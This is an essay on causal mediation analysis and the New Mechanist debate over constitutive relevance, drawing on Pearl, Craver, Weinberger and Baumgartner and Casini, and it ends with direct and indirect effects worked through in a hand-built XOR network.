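Suppose that X affects Y directly and also through a mediator M, so that the graph contains both X → Y and X → M → Y. Write M(x) for the value that M takes when someone sets X to x, and Y(x) for the value that Y takes. Write Y(x, m) for the value of Y when someone sets X to x and M to m. If X changes from 0 to 1, there are four effects to define:

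- The *total effect* is Y(1) − Y(0), the whole change in Y by every path.
- The *controlled direct effect* is Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), the change in Y while someone holds M at a chosen value m. There is one such effect for each m.
- The *natural direct effect* is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0), the change in Y when X changes but M keeps the value it had before.
- The *natural indirect effect* is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0), the change in Y when X stays put but M takes the value that it would have had if X had changed.

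For a population, one averages each difference over the individuals in it.

Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced the natural direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, calling it the "pure" direct effect. Pearl (2001) gave it its present name in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. A year earlier, Pearl had seen no operational meaning in an indirect effect. Holding M fixed blocks the path through M, but the direct path has no variable on it that could be held fixed to block it. The solution was to keep X unchanged and set M to the value it would have taken if X had changed.

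Pearl's examples show why people want these quantities. A birth-control pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which promote clots. Its total effect therefore depends on how likely the women in a study are to become pregnant, whereas its direct effect is more stable. In a discrimination case, a US court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else the same. With race as X and qualifications as M, that is a question about a natural direct effect.

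### Why the parts may not add up

It is natural to expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total. Often they don't, as a small example shows. Let X and M each be 0 or 1, with M = X and

Y = X + M + 2XM

Setting X and M separately gives four possible results:

| X | M | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

Without intervention, the system is always in the top row or the bottom row, so changing X from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 4 − 0 = 4. The natural direct effect is the change in Y when X becomes 1 and M stays at 0, which is 1. The natural indirect effect is the change in Y when X stays at 0 and M becomes 1, which is also 1. These two effects add up to only 2. The controlled direct effect is 1 when M is held at 0 and 3 when M is held at 1.

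The missing 2 comes from the term 2XM, which is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of X depends on the value of M and vice versa. This term contributes only when X and M are both 1. The test of the direct path keeps M at 0 and the test of the indirect path keeps X at 0, so neither includes it. If Y were X + M, the total effect would be 2, and the direct and indirect effects would account for all of it.

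Pearl's correct formula subtracts the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. Start with X = 1 and Y = 4, and move M alone back to the value it would have if X were 0. Y falls to 1, so the reverse indirect effect is 1 − 4 = −3. The total effect is then 1 − (−3) = 4. This works for any equations, because the formula only adds and subtracts the same term:

Y(1) − Y(0) = [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0)] − [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1)]

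In a linear system, reversing a change just reverses the sign of its effect, and the formula turns back into an ordinary sum.

The question "how much of the effect goes through M?" therefore has no single answer, even for someone who knows every equation. The answer depends on the contrast, meaning the value X starts from and the value it moves to. If X starts at 0, moving M alone gains 1 of the 4 units. If X starts at 1, moving M back alone loses 3 of them. Both figures are right. The gain measures what M's response produces while X stays at 0, and the loss measures how much of the result depends on that response.

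Using only one of them can be badly misleading. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and whose treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of treatment on this patient is zero. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the patient recovers if treated and not otherwise. The reverse indirect effect shows the aspirin's role, because taking the aspirin away from the treated patient prevents the recovery.

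These measures also show what substitution missed about the boulder. Its total effect on survival is 0, but its natural direct effect is −1, because a walker who didn't duck would die. The natural indirect effect is 0, because ducking when there is no boulder doesn't affect survival. The reverse indirect effect is −1, because a walker who faces a boulder and stays upright dies.

In medicine, natural effects are hard to measure because they combine what would happen to a person under treatment with what would happen to the same person without it. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe the experiment needed to measure them. The experimenter would withhold the treatment, record the mediator M, return the person to their original state, and then give the treatment while holding M at the recorded value. Returning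 a person to their original state is usually impossible, especially when the outcome is death. Robins and Greenland showed that randomizing the treatment alone can't separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, even if each person goes through both conditions in turn. Researchers can return a trained network to its original state exactly, which lets them measure indirect effects in language models.

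### The cholesterol drug

None of this shows that mediators explain anything. Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, uses an imagined drug to argue that they do. The drug lowers cholesterol but also raises blood pressure, and its developers suspect that it works better in people with higher blood pressure. They could develop a second drug to prevent the rise in blood pressure, but they don't know whether doing so would be worthwhile.

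They need to know the natural direct effect, which is how far cholesterol would fall if people took the drug but kept the blood pressure they would have had without it. If this effect is zero, the drug works only when it raises blood pressure, and the second drug would cancel the benefit of the first. For patients who already take the drug, a doctor might want to know what stopping it would do if their blood pressure stayed up. This is the direct effect of the reverse change, and it is generally not the negative of the first effect.

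The scientists need to consider the blood pressure people would naturally have. Setting it to a level it would never reach, with or without the drug, wouldn't show what the direct path contributes in ordinary use. Weinberger compares using the natural level to testing the refrigerator by pressing the button. The test is informative because closing the door would put the button in the same position. If the button had some third position, putting it there would show nothing about how the door turns off the light.

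Weinberger argues that mediators explain because they help people predict whether X would still affect Y in other circumstances, most obviously when a path is broken, but also in a different population. The natural direct effect stays the same across populations in which the mediator has the same value before treatment, even if the treatment changes the mediator differently in each.

The numbers from the worked example illustrate both cases. Let X be taking the drug, M raised blood pressure and Y the fall in cholesterol, in arbitrary units. In the original population, the drug lowers cholesterol by 4. Adding a second drug that keeps blood pressure down leaves a fall of 1, which is the natural direct effect. In people whose blood pressure is normal and doesn't respond to the drug, the fall is also 1. In people whose blood pressure is already high and stays high, the fall is 3. Someone who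 knew only the total effect would have predicted 4 for everyone. These predictions assume that all the groups share the same equation for Y, so they depend partly on modularity.

An explanation that includes the mediator is therefore deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense. Weinberger concludes that components can belong in an explanation because they are mediators, without any special "mechanistic" kind of explanation. A mediator can deepen an explanation even when, as in this case, nobody knows how the drug raises blood pressure or why that affects cholesterol. Weinberger accepts that people will sometimes want to know these things.

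### Choosing the variables

Whether a path counts as direct depends on which variables are in the model, as with the refrigerator's switch. If we added a liver enzyme through which the cholesterol drug acts, we would relabel the direct path as indirect, but taking the drug while blood pressure stays normal would still lower cholesterol by 1.

Adding variables can make an effect easier to test. Robins and Richardson discuss an example of Pearl's about smoking, which can cause heart attacks both through high blood pressure and in other ways. The natural direct effect of smoking is the effect it would have if smokers kept the blood pressure of non-smokers, and no one can arrange that directly. But smoking can be divided into nicotine and everything else in the cigarette. If nicotine causes heart attacks only through blood pressure, and the other substances don't affect blood pressure, then the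 natural direct effect of smoking is the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes, which an ordinary trial could measure.

Other choices, such as the scale of the outcome, change the numbers themselves. Recording log₃(1 + 2Y) instead of Y in the worked example turns the outcomes 0, 1 and 4 into 0, 1 and 2. The total effect is then 2, the direct and indirect effects are 1 each, and the interaction is zero. Rescaling cannot remove the interaction for the aspirin patient, who either recovers or doesn't. So when the direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total effect, this sometimes reflects the mechanism and sometimes only the scale chosen for the outcome.

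Menzies's definition of a component also admits the quarter-neurons that Franklin-Hall used against the New Mechanists. Each quarter's state lies on the path from input to output, and an experimenter could in principle disturb one quarter without changing how the next responds, so even this arbitrary division meets the definition, including its modularity requirement. Ion channels support answers to more what-if questions, such as what a drug that blocks only sodium channels would do. This makes them better components than the quarters, but the quarters still qualify.

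### A kite that sharpens pencils

Machamer and colleagues object that an arrow doesn't show *how* one thing brings about the next. Cartwright has a related objection about the arrangement of the parts, illustrated with a machine by the cartoonist Rube Goldberg. A flying kite pulls open the door of a cage. Moths escape from the cage and eat a flannel shirt, and as the shirt gets lighter, a shoe comes down on a switch. After several more steps, another cage lifts and a woodpecker pecks a pencil sharp. We can represent each step with a variable and each link with an equation, and then derive that the pencil becomes sharp if the kite flies. Menzies's standard counts this chain of variables and equations as the mechanism.

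The chain is useful because it shows that no pencils will be sharpened if someone holds the first door shut, and that one can lift the woodpecker's cage by hand if there is no wind. But if a pulley splits, the door stays shut even when the kite flies. The equations don't include the pulleys, so they can't explain this failure. The kite string runs under one pulley and over a higher one to the top of the door, but indefinitely many other arrangements would satisfy the same equations. Someone who wants to repair the machine or build a better one needs to know the arrangement.

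An interventionist can reply, as with RNA and protein, that the chain was too coarse. One can insert the tension in the string and the turning of each pulley between the kite and the door. The same reply works for the sodium channel, whose turning section and opening pore can each become a variable. Each added variable also deepens the explanation, because it lets us answer what-if questions that we couldn't answer with the old chain. The information that seemed to be missing about an activity is therefore information about further variables.

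The New Mechanists are in a weak position to object that this reply never reaches the last arrow, because they also stop at whichever activities researchers in their field consider unproblematic. But the reply works only for things that the input changes. The turning of a pulley is a mediator because the kite causes it, but the kite does not cause the pulley to be above the door. The pulley's position therefore never appears on the path, however many mediators someone inserts, and by Menzies's definition it is not part of the mechanism. According to 清水, Menzies left the relation between causal and spatial organization as an open problem.

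Woodward's broader account can include the arrangement of the pulleys as a variable that interacts with the kite. Let K be 1 if the kite flies, L be 1 if the pulleys are sound and in place, and D be 1 if the door opens. Then D = K × L, and the model now predicts that the door won't open if a pulley splits. Cartwright considers this solution and admits that no fact settles whether to represent the arrangement separately or in the equations. But L is an odd variable. It stands for a whole design, so its description holds most of the information and the equation holds very little. Causal modelling also often requires probabilities for its variables, and there may be no meaningful probability that such a machine exists.

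Cartwright worries that, in practice, people will leave L out. A researcher can easily see whether a kite is flying and whether a pencil is sharp, and so can establish that one causes the other without looking at the pulleys. Public agencies publish lists of "what works" in schools or policing based on trials in a few places. A listed policy may fail in a place that lacks the arrangement that made it work in the trials.

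Finer variables also help only if someone could change them separately, and adding them to a graph doesn't guarantee that. Robins and Richardson show this by altering the smoking example. In their version, nicotine raises blood pressure through receptors in the neck and damages arteries through identical receptors in the heart, and the body also makes its own nicotine. To isolate the path through the heart, someone would have to keep cigarette nicotine away from the neck while letting the body's own nicotine reach it. They imagine attaching a chemical tag to the nicotine in cigarettes and surrounding the cells in the neck with a "nano-cage" that catches only tagged molecules. They leave open whether such a remote possibility is enough to give the direct effect a meaning.

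Choosing which variable to insert is a further problem. The person who looked for a broken pulley already knew that the machine had pulleys, and biologists inserted the opening of a pore because they had found a protein with a pore in it. A what-if account can show afterwards that a new variable was worth including. It can also reveal that a chain is still too coarse, because some intervention will have a result the chain doesn't predict. It gives much less guidance about where to look next, and in these examples that guidance came from knowledge of the parts.

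## Whether a component is anything more than a mediator

Knowing a system's parts can help people find mediators, but this doesn't settle whether a component is anything more than a mediator. If components are only mediators, explaining by parts is just one way of tracing causes. New Mechanists call the relation between a phenomenon and its components *constitutive relevance*, and much of the dispute since 2007 has been about one proposed test for it.

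### The rat in the maze

Craver made the proposal, *mutual manipulability*, in the book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Let W be the activity of a whole system and P the activity of something inside it. P is constitutively relevant to W if three conditions hold:

1. The thing that does P is a part of the system.
2. When an ideal intervention sets P to some value p, W takes a value that depends on p.
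3. When an ideal intervention sets W to some value w, P takes a value that depends on w.

Weinberger retells Craver's example of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. It becomes active when a rat runs a maze, which meets the third condition. But this activity might be a side effect of running that plays no role in finding the way. To rule that out, researchers have to stimulate or disable the hippocampus and see whether the rat gets better or worse at the maze. Scientists discovered the hippocampus's role in spatial memory by combining both kinds of experiment.

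According to Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Craver wanted this test to do two things. The first was to identify a relation other than causation. A whole and its components overlap and depend on each other, whereas a cause doesn't overlap with its effect or depend on it. The second was to separate components from everything else in the system, so that people could judge an explanation in neuroscience by whether it includes all the components and nothing more.

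### Why nobody can change only the whole

An experimenter could "change the maze-running" by putting the rat into the maze or by changing how the run turns out. Weinberger points out that these are different interventions, since a rat that starts a maze may never finish it. An experimenter who carried the rat to the exit would guarantee the outcome but learn nothing about the hippocampus.

Baumgartner and Gebharter raised a deeper objection in 2016, arguing that the third condition can never hold. An ideal intervention on W has to affect P only through W. But W *supervenes* on the activities of the parts, so W can't change unless at least one of them does. Suppose that W is the number of neurons firing in a group of three. Nobody can raise W from one to two without making another neuron fire, and that firing isn't a later effect of the rise in the count.

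Baumgartner and Gebharter consider three ways to interpret an intervention on the whole: it changes the whole, which then changes the part; it changes the part, which then changes the whole; or it changes both at once. The first two require causation between a whole and its own part, which most participants in the debate reject. A standard reason, from the philosopher David Lewis, is that saying a whole sentence does not cause saying its first half. The third breaks the rule that an ideal intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable it targets.

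Romero, in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), presents the conflict as an inconsistent triad:

- If an ideal intervention on one thing changes another, the first is a cause of the second (Woodward).
- Ideal interventions on a whole change its components, and the reverse (Craver).
- Wholes and their parts do not cause each other.

Romero keeps the ban on causation between wholes and parts, but proposes testing constitutive relevance with *fat-handed* interventions, which act on one variable and also affect the other by a separate route. Weinberger replies that any intervention on a part is fat-handed with respect to its whole, even if the part is irrelevant to the phenomenon. Fat-handedness therefore can't distinguish components from irrelevant parts. To do that, Romero still needs mutual manipulability, and so must decide whether to change the start of the run or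 its outcome.

In 2020, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel proposed a narrower version, in which the intervention directly changes at most one activity at each level below the whole. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, objects that living things rarely meet this condition. A touch on a roundworm's head activates several sensory neurons at once, and each neuron has many channels that open in parallel. Even in a simple chain, the condition would identify only the first activity, because the intervention affects the later ones indirectly.

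Another approach is to stop looking for a direct relation between levels. Craver and Bechtel, in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, had already suggested that claims about causation between levels combine an ordinary causal claim with a constitutive one. Putting the rat in the maze causes activity in its hippocampus, and this activity is part of the run. On this analysis, the run as a whole doesn't cause anything in the hippocampus.

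### Splitting the phenomenon in two

Harinen, in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness*, removes both problems with one change. The single variable W becomes two, an input (the rat enters the maze) and an output (the rat reaches the end). The hippocampal activity P lies between them:

Input → P → Output

The ambiguity is gone because the third condition now requires that an intervention on the input change P, and the second requires that an intervention on P change the output. The interventions can also be ideal, because P is not part of the input or the output.

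Weinberger thinks this repair gives up what Craver wanted to defend. Craver takes his account of ordinary causes from Woodward, so if Craver's mechanisms explain distinctively, they must do so through the relation between whole and part. A good account of constitutive relevance should show what that relation contributes. But Harinen's version contains only two causal relations, from input to P and from P to output. These are the same kind that hold between successive components, and nothing in the version places P at a lower level than the input or the output.

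Harinen could say that the phenomenon is the causal relation between input and output, and that P is a part of that relation. Weinberger answers that such part-whole relations are easy to construct. Anyone can take a chain X → Y → Z, name it C, and observe that Y is a part of C and neither its cause nor its effect, but naming the chain doesn't produce a new kind of explanation.

Weinberger concludes only that mechanists haven't shown that the whole-part relation explains anything beyond what the causal relations explain, leaving open whether they could. The argument also depends on accepting a repair like Harinen's, which is why later authors either defend a version of that repair or try to define constitution without it.

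### Matched experiments on a worm

In 2021 Craver accepted the split. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich use the roundworm *C. elegans* as their example. When someone touches the worm's head (the input), it backs up (the output). They argue that constitutive relevance is *causal betweenness*, which means that a component's activity is an effect of the input and a cause of the output, and that a continuous process runs from input to output through it. In their view, experiments provide evidence of this relation but don't define it.

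Their *matched interlevel experiments* are of three types. Take a touch-sensing neuron called ALML:

- *Bottom-up inhibition.* Touch the head while silencing the neuron. If the worm stays put or backs up differently, the touch needs the neuron's activity to have its usual result. The touch might still have no effect on the neuron, which could be active all the time.
- *Bottom-up excitation.* Stimulate the neuron. If the worm backs up, the neuron's activity can cause the output, but perhaps a touch never produces that activity.
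- *Top-down activation.* Touch the head, record from the neuron and check that the worm backs up. If the neuron's activity changes, the touch affects it during a successful response. The neuron may still contribute nothing to that response.

The results must also match. A touch might make the neuron fire in bursts, while an experimenter might make the worm turn by driving the neuron at a steady 80 pulses per second. Both count as "activation", but they are different activities. The amount of activity also matters, since extreme stimulation can kill ALML, while brushing the worm's head only makes it fire faster. Craver and colleagues therefore require activities of the same kind in overlapping ranges. They admit they can't yet say in general what counts as the same kind or as enough overlap.

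The similarity to mediation analysis is close, and they welcome it. For example, stimulating an untouched worm's neuron to exactly the level that a touch would produce would measure the natural indirect effect of the touch.

Passing all these tests is enough to establish that something is a component, but a component can fail them. Each of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma alone, so removing one may change nothing. Without a bicycle's *bottom bracket*, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle. But pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can make the bicycle move along a flat road by activating the bracket. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component because it takes part in an event that happens between the pedalling and the motion.

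### Three readings of "between"

Baumgartner and Casini reject this repair and agree with Weinberger that it turns constitutive explanation into causal explanation. In the new version, an experimenter changes the worm's input or output but never the phenomenon itself, which is how the output depends on the input. Changing that would take something like rewiring the worm's nervous system. The new version therefore loses the mutual dependence between whole and part that Craver originally proposed.

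They also argue that "causally between" is ambiguous, and that none of its three possible meanings fits the experiments.

Perhaps a component only has to lie on a chain of arrows from input to output. Top-down activation establishes the arrow into the component, and either of the bottom-up experiments establishes the arrow out of it. The other bottom-up experiment and the matching condition would then be unnecessary.

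*In a process.* Perhaps the input's influence must actually be able to travel through the component. This is more demanding, because a path can exist along which nothing gets through. For example, suppose that a drug lowers testosterone, and that testosterone below some threshold makes hair grow. If the drug can't bring testosterone below the threshold, it can't make hair grow this way. Here the matching condition is useful, but Baumgartner and Casini construct a case in which the experiments still give the wrong answer. There are two intermediate variables, N and R. R is on whenever the input is on, while the behaviour of N and of the output depends on which of three background conditions holds:

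| Background | When N is on | When the output is on | Experiment that N passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | when R and N are both on | inhibition |
| 2 | only if someone stimulates it | when N is on | excitation |
| 3 | when the input is on | when R is on | top-down activation |

The input never influences the output through N, because in the first two backgrounds the input doesn't affect N, and in the third N doesn't affect the output. But an experimenter who happened to run each experiment in the background shown would conclude that N is a component.

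The example shows a gap in the conditions as Craver and colleagues state them, but the gap is easy to close. N doesn't pass all three experiments in any single background, so requiring the same background throughout is enough. Baumgartner and Casini themselves recommend a standard test with this requirement. The experimenter keeps the background stable, holds R at the value it would have had without the change of input, and checks whether the input still affects the output.

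The bracket doesn't fit either of these meanings, since pedalling has no effect on it. Perhaps "between" also covers modulating a process, so that it includes stable conditions that affect how well the process works. Baumgartner and Casini reply that something the input doesn't influence isn't causally between input and output, even if it is located between them in space and time. Counting such conditions as components would also let in gravity, mild temperatures and the friction of the road. Craver and colleagues could restrict the list to parts of the bicycle, but they had given up defining phenomena by a whole system that acts, because they thought such definitions had misled people about constitution. This is the strongest of the three criticisms. Craver and colleagues could meet it by no longer counting the bracket as a component, but they would then have to admit that mechanisms depend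 on parts that aren't components.

### Coupling that nobody can break

Baumgartner and Casini propose a definition that turns the original difficulty into an advantage. Nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, and they take this impossibility to be what constitution is. They first set out this *No De-Coupling* theory in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017). An activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon W if and only if it belongs to a set of activities that meets four conditions:

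- *Parthood.* Whenever the activities in the set occur, they are part of an occurrence of W in space and time.
- *Coupling.* Every cause of W in the model is also a cause of at least one activity in the set.
- *Minimality.* No activity can be left out of the set without breaking the coupling.
- *No de-coupling.* The coupling persists however many further variables someone adds to the model.

In the example of the three neurons, W is the number that are firing. Anything that changes W has to change at least one neuron, so the three together are coupled to it. If we left one of them out, something that acted on that neuron alone would change W without changing the other two. No further cause of W will break the coupling, because it would also have to change at least one of the three neurons.

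Researchers can't prove that a coupling is unbreakable, but they can infer it after enough serious attempts to change the phenomenon without changing anything in the set have failed. A purely causal model could represent all the data by giving each cause two effects, one on the whole and one on a part, but it couldn't explain, as constitution does, why the two effects always occur together. This is an *abductive* argument, which supports a hypothesis by how well that hypothesis would explain the evidence. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* (2020), found that the theory describes experiments on memory better than mutual manipulability does.

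The theory defines a relation that differs from mediation, because coupled activities don't cause the whole. But its four conditions don't require the parts to be organized. The weight of a bag of sand and the weights of its grains satisfy all four, since nothing can change the bag's weight without changing the weight of some grain. New Mechanists don't regard such an aggregate as a mechanism, so No De-Coupling gives at most part of what they need.

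### Do levels survive?

Kistler objects that causal betweenness abolishes levels. Suppose a worm's reaction is a chain of neural activities. Each activity has its own input and output, so the same analysis replaces it with a chain of molecular activities, and so on down. Only one long chain at the bottom remains, and "neuron firing" and "backing up" are just labels for stretches of it. Kistler calls this view "mechanistic nihilism". The view would face a problem if there is no bottom level, or if causation has no place in fundamental physics, as some philosophers think. It also seems to conflict with practice, since scientists touch and observe whole worms as well as molecules.

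Kistler would keep the experiments but assign each variable to a level. Researchers touch the worm's head with an instrument about the size of the head, measure a neuron with an electrode, and watch the whole worm through a magnifying glass. These experiments establish only causal relations, some of them between variables at different levels. Researchers then combine the results into one model and add constitutive relations wherever a neuron is inside the worm and its activity falls between the input and the output.

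Kistler's argument seems only partly successful. A longer chain doesn't make the shorter one unreal, just as the refrigerator's switch still works after someone adds the electrical contact to the graph. Craver and colleagues can therefore accept the substitution and still intervene on whole neurons. Kistler's second step adds location inside the worm, which is the kind of part-whole relation that Weinberger considers easy to establish.

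In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa replies that Kistler's appeal to practice is relevant only if matched experiments are meant to describe how scientists work. If Craver and colleagues are only offering sufficient conditions, it doesn't matter whether scientists think in these terms. Aizawa doubts that philosophers of science would care much about conditions that nobody uses, and concludes that Kistler's objection holds for mechanisms by which an identifiable thing, such as a worm, does something.

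More importantly, Aizawa argues that scientists often establish constitutive relations without experiments across levels. For example, a grey patch looks darker on a white background than on a black one. In 1953 Horace Barlow reported cells in the frog's retina that fire more when light falls on the centre of the area they respond to, and less when it falls on the edge. Barlow proposed that such cells produce the contrast effect in perception. He proposed this because the cells would explain the effect, not because he had tested frogs that were seeing the contrast.

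Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley did something similar in 1952. They held the voltage across a squid nerve fibre's membrane at a chosen value and measured the current, first with sodium in the surrounding fluid, then without it, then with it again. The early current flowed inwards when sodium was present and outwards when it was absent. They could not measure the movement of sodium directly, but they inferred that the membrane had begun to let sodium through, and that sodium, which carries a positive charge, was moving to wherever its concentration was lower.

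This second example supports a distinct constitutive relation more strongly than Aizawa suggests. A current across a membrane is charge moving across it. If sodium ions carry the early current, their movement constitutes that current rather than causing it a moment later. The movement also mediates causally between the change in voltage and the reading on the instrument.

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, also uses work on the action potential, the brief voltage spike that travels along a neuron, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Şerban argues that matched experiments avoid incoherence only because they replace the hierarchy of wholes and parts with a sequence in time, and that this reduces constitution to causal mediation. Experiments on the action potential that meet the formal requirements establish mediation, and we don't have to interpret them as showing anything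 more. For instance, suppose that a drug blocks a neuron's sodium channels and a stimulus no longer produces a spike. Together with recordings of the channels opening, this shows that the stimulus works through the channels, and we can describe that result without calling them components.

Şerban argues that once constitution is identified with causal betweenness, defenders cannot rescue it by distinguishing two types of it, claiming that it has explanatory value of its own, or appealing to levels. On this view, mechanistic research explains well because it has sophisticated methods for studying causal structure at many scales.

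This argument is hard for Craver and colleagues to answer, since they make the identification themselves. It has less force against Baumgartner and Casini, who reject the identification. It also doesn't show that the sodium current and the movement of sodium ions are related as cause and effect.

### Blood flow, oxygen and a sheet of paper

Mental tasks increase blood flow in the brain, which is what many brain-imaging studies measure. Craver treats the increase as a side effect, on the grounds that preventing it would not stop anyone from performing the task. This means it doesn't cause the output, so an account based on mediators also excludes it, as does causal betweenness. Baumgartner and Casini are right that failing the matched experiments proves nothing, since real components can also fail them, but this is a limitation of the experiments. If components are simply whatever lies causally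 between input and output, blood flow is not a component, and a standard test for mediation could show this.

Mutual manipulability gives a less definite answer than Craver's use of it suggests. His stated condition for calling a part irrelevant is both that changing the whole doesn't affect the part and that changing the part doesn't affect the whole. Performing the task does affect blood flow, so only the second half of this condition holds. Craver and colleagues now say that such mixed results leave it undecided whether the part is relevant.

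No De-Coupling also seems to give the wrong result for blood flow. Suppose that two groups of neurons, A and B, make up the activity, and that blood flow rises whenever A is active. Every cause of the performance acts on A or B, and therefore affects blood flow or B. Blood flow and B then appear to form a minimal coupled set, with blood flow in A's place. Baumgartner and Casini might answer that a drug could suppress the change in blood flow and so break the coupling. That answer needs a stricter condition than the one they state, which requires only that each cause of the performance also be a cause of something in the set.

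Oxygen is a background condition for a forest fire, because a burning match starts the fire only where there is oxygen but doesn't produce the oxygen. Similarly, a beating heart supplies the brain with oxygen while a person completes words from their first letters, but Craver's book doesn't count the heartbeat as part of the mechanism for that task. Oxygen isn't a mediator either, because the input doesn't change it. Only the wider reading of betweenness, which also includes the bracket, includes oxygen.

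Baumgartner and Casini exclude the bracket because, they say, it is independent of the bicycle's movement. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that the bracket causally influences the movement. They could rely on minimality instead. Rust in the bracket slows the bicycle only by slowing the spindle, so a set that contains the spindle doesn't need the bracket.

Kistler would rather include stable parts, and thinks that the same experiments can detect them. But the top-down experiment tests whether the part changes when the input does, and a stable part doesn't change. Inhibition can show that the process needs the bracket, but it would also show that the process needs oxygen. Whether to include stable parts matters for trained neural networks because their weights are standing conditions too, yet they determine what every neuron does.

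The last case is a mediator outside the system, such as the digits someone writes down while multiplying two numbers on paper. The digits are effects of the question and causes of the answer, so they are causally between the two. Craver's original test excluded them if the system was the person, because the paper is not part of the person. Craver and colleagues dropped the requirement that a component be part of the system, which they considered uninformative because "the system" can simply mean everything involved. On their account, the digits are components. Some philosophers have used matched experiments in this way to argue that a wearable holographic device is part of its user's thinking. Baumgartner and Casini object that the experiments are biased towards this conclusion, because they can show that something is a component but never that it isn't.

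No De-Coupling keeps the parthood condition, but whether the paper the digits are written on meets it depends on first deciding whether the system is the person alone or the person with the paper. For Weinberger, the digits explain the answer because they are mediators, whether or not anyone calls them components.

### What decomposition can still contribute

If components are mediators, New Mechanists can no longer claim that a special relation between levels explains in its own way. They can still say that a list of mediators is often not enough for an explanation, and the best support for this comes from organization. Like the pulleys in the pencil-sharpening machine, a bicycle's bracket and a network's weights are not on the causal path, although modellers can add them as variables that influence it from outside. The remaining disagreement is about which facts an explanation needs, and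 there the New Mechanists have a good case. However, Weinberger notes that physical organization plays no explicit role in their account of explanation, although they consider it important, and leaves open that a general account of how a mechanism's behaviour depends on organization could show why levels matter.

The case for *activities* is less secure. Craver and colleagues haven't finished their account of how causes produce their effects, and they admit it would have to cover mechanisms that work by prevention, such as how lactose switches on enzyme production. But knowing about activities clearly helps with discovery. Hodgkin and Huxley knew how charged particles behave, so they could infer a flow of sodium that they couldn't measure.

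As for *levels*, a modeller has to know which variables in a causal model are parts of which. Suppose a model of the squid's nerve fibre contained both the early current and the movement of the ions that carry it. No experiment could show how changing the current affects the fibre while the ions' movement stays fixed. Kistler describes how, in 2015, Woodward relaxed the definition of an ideal intervention for such cases, so that an intervention on a variable may also change whatever that variable supervenes on. To apply this definition, the modeller must already know which relations are constitutive. Mediation analysis can't identify them, because it starts from variables that someone could, at least in principle, set separately.

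## Both accounts applied to one small network

A neural network with two hidden units is small enough for a person to list every part and work out every intervention by hand, so both accounts can be applied in full. The task is *exclusive-or* (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. According to the Stanford course slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit can't compute some very simple functions, and XOR is the standard example. The output has to rise with x₂ when x₁ is 0 and fall with x₂ when x₁ is 1, but a weighted sum gives x₂ the same weight in both cases.

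Two hidden units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z), the nonlinear function in most modern networks. Then the network is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)  
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) wrote these weights by hand in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, and they warn that training would usually not produce such clean whole numbers. The experiments below and the two networks that follow are invented to compare the accounts.

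### Counting and cancelling

Decomposition starts with what each unit does. On these inputs, h₁ counts how many inputs are on, and h₂ detects whether both are on. The output unit subtracts twice h₂ from the count, so the output is zero when both are on.

Disabling each unit in turn supports this description. With h₂ fixed at 0, the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the network only counts the active inputs. With h₁ fixed at 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and −2.

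The network's output depends on the arrangement of its units as well as on the units themselves. If we change the weight on h₂ from −2 to −1, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is the function OR (1 when at least one input is on). Both units do what they did before, but the network now computes a different function. Like the pulleys in Cartwright's machine, the weight affects the result but is not a mediator.

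Recording the units without intervening could suggest the wrong arrangement. On all four inputs, h₂ equals max(0, h₁ − 1), so the recordings fit a network in which h₂ gets its input from h₁. Setting h₁ by hand rules this out, because h₂ doesn't change.

### What each unit carries

For three changes of input, this table gives the indirect effect through each hidden unit, with the other unit left at its old value.

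| Change of input | Change in y | Through h₁ alone | Through h₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | +2 | −2 |

In each row, the two indirect effects add up to the total effect because y is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂, with no interaction between them. Expressing them as shares of the total still makes little sense, because in the top row h₂ would carry 200 per cent of the effect and h₁ would carry −100 per cent. In the bottom row, the two effects cancel and the output doesn't change, as with the boulder and the ducking walker.

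In the middle row, h₂ carries none of the effect, although it is a component of the network's mechanism for XOR. Changing the input from (0, 0) to (0, 1) doesn't affect h₂, and silencing it makes no difference because it is already silent. Of the three matched experiments that Craver and colleagues describe, only stimulation would show that h₂ matters. Someone who studied only this input change would probably leave h₂ out of the explanation.

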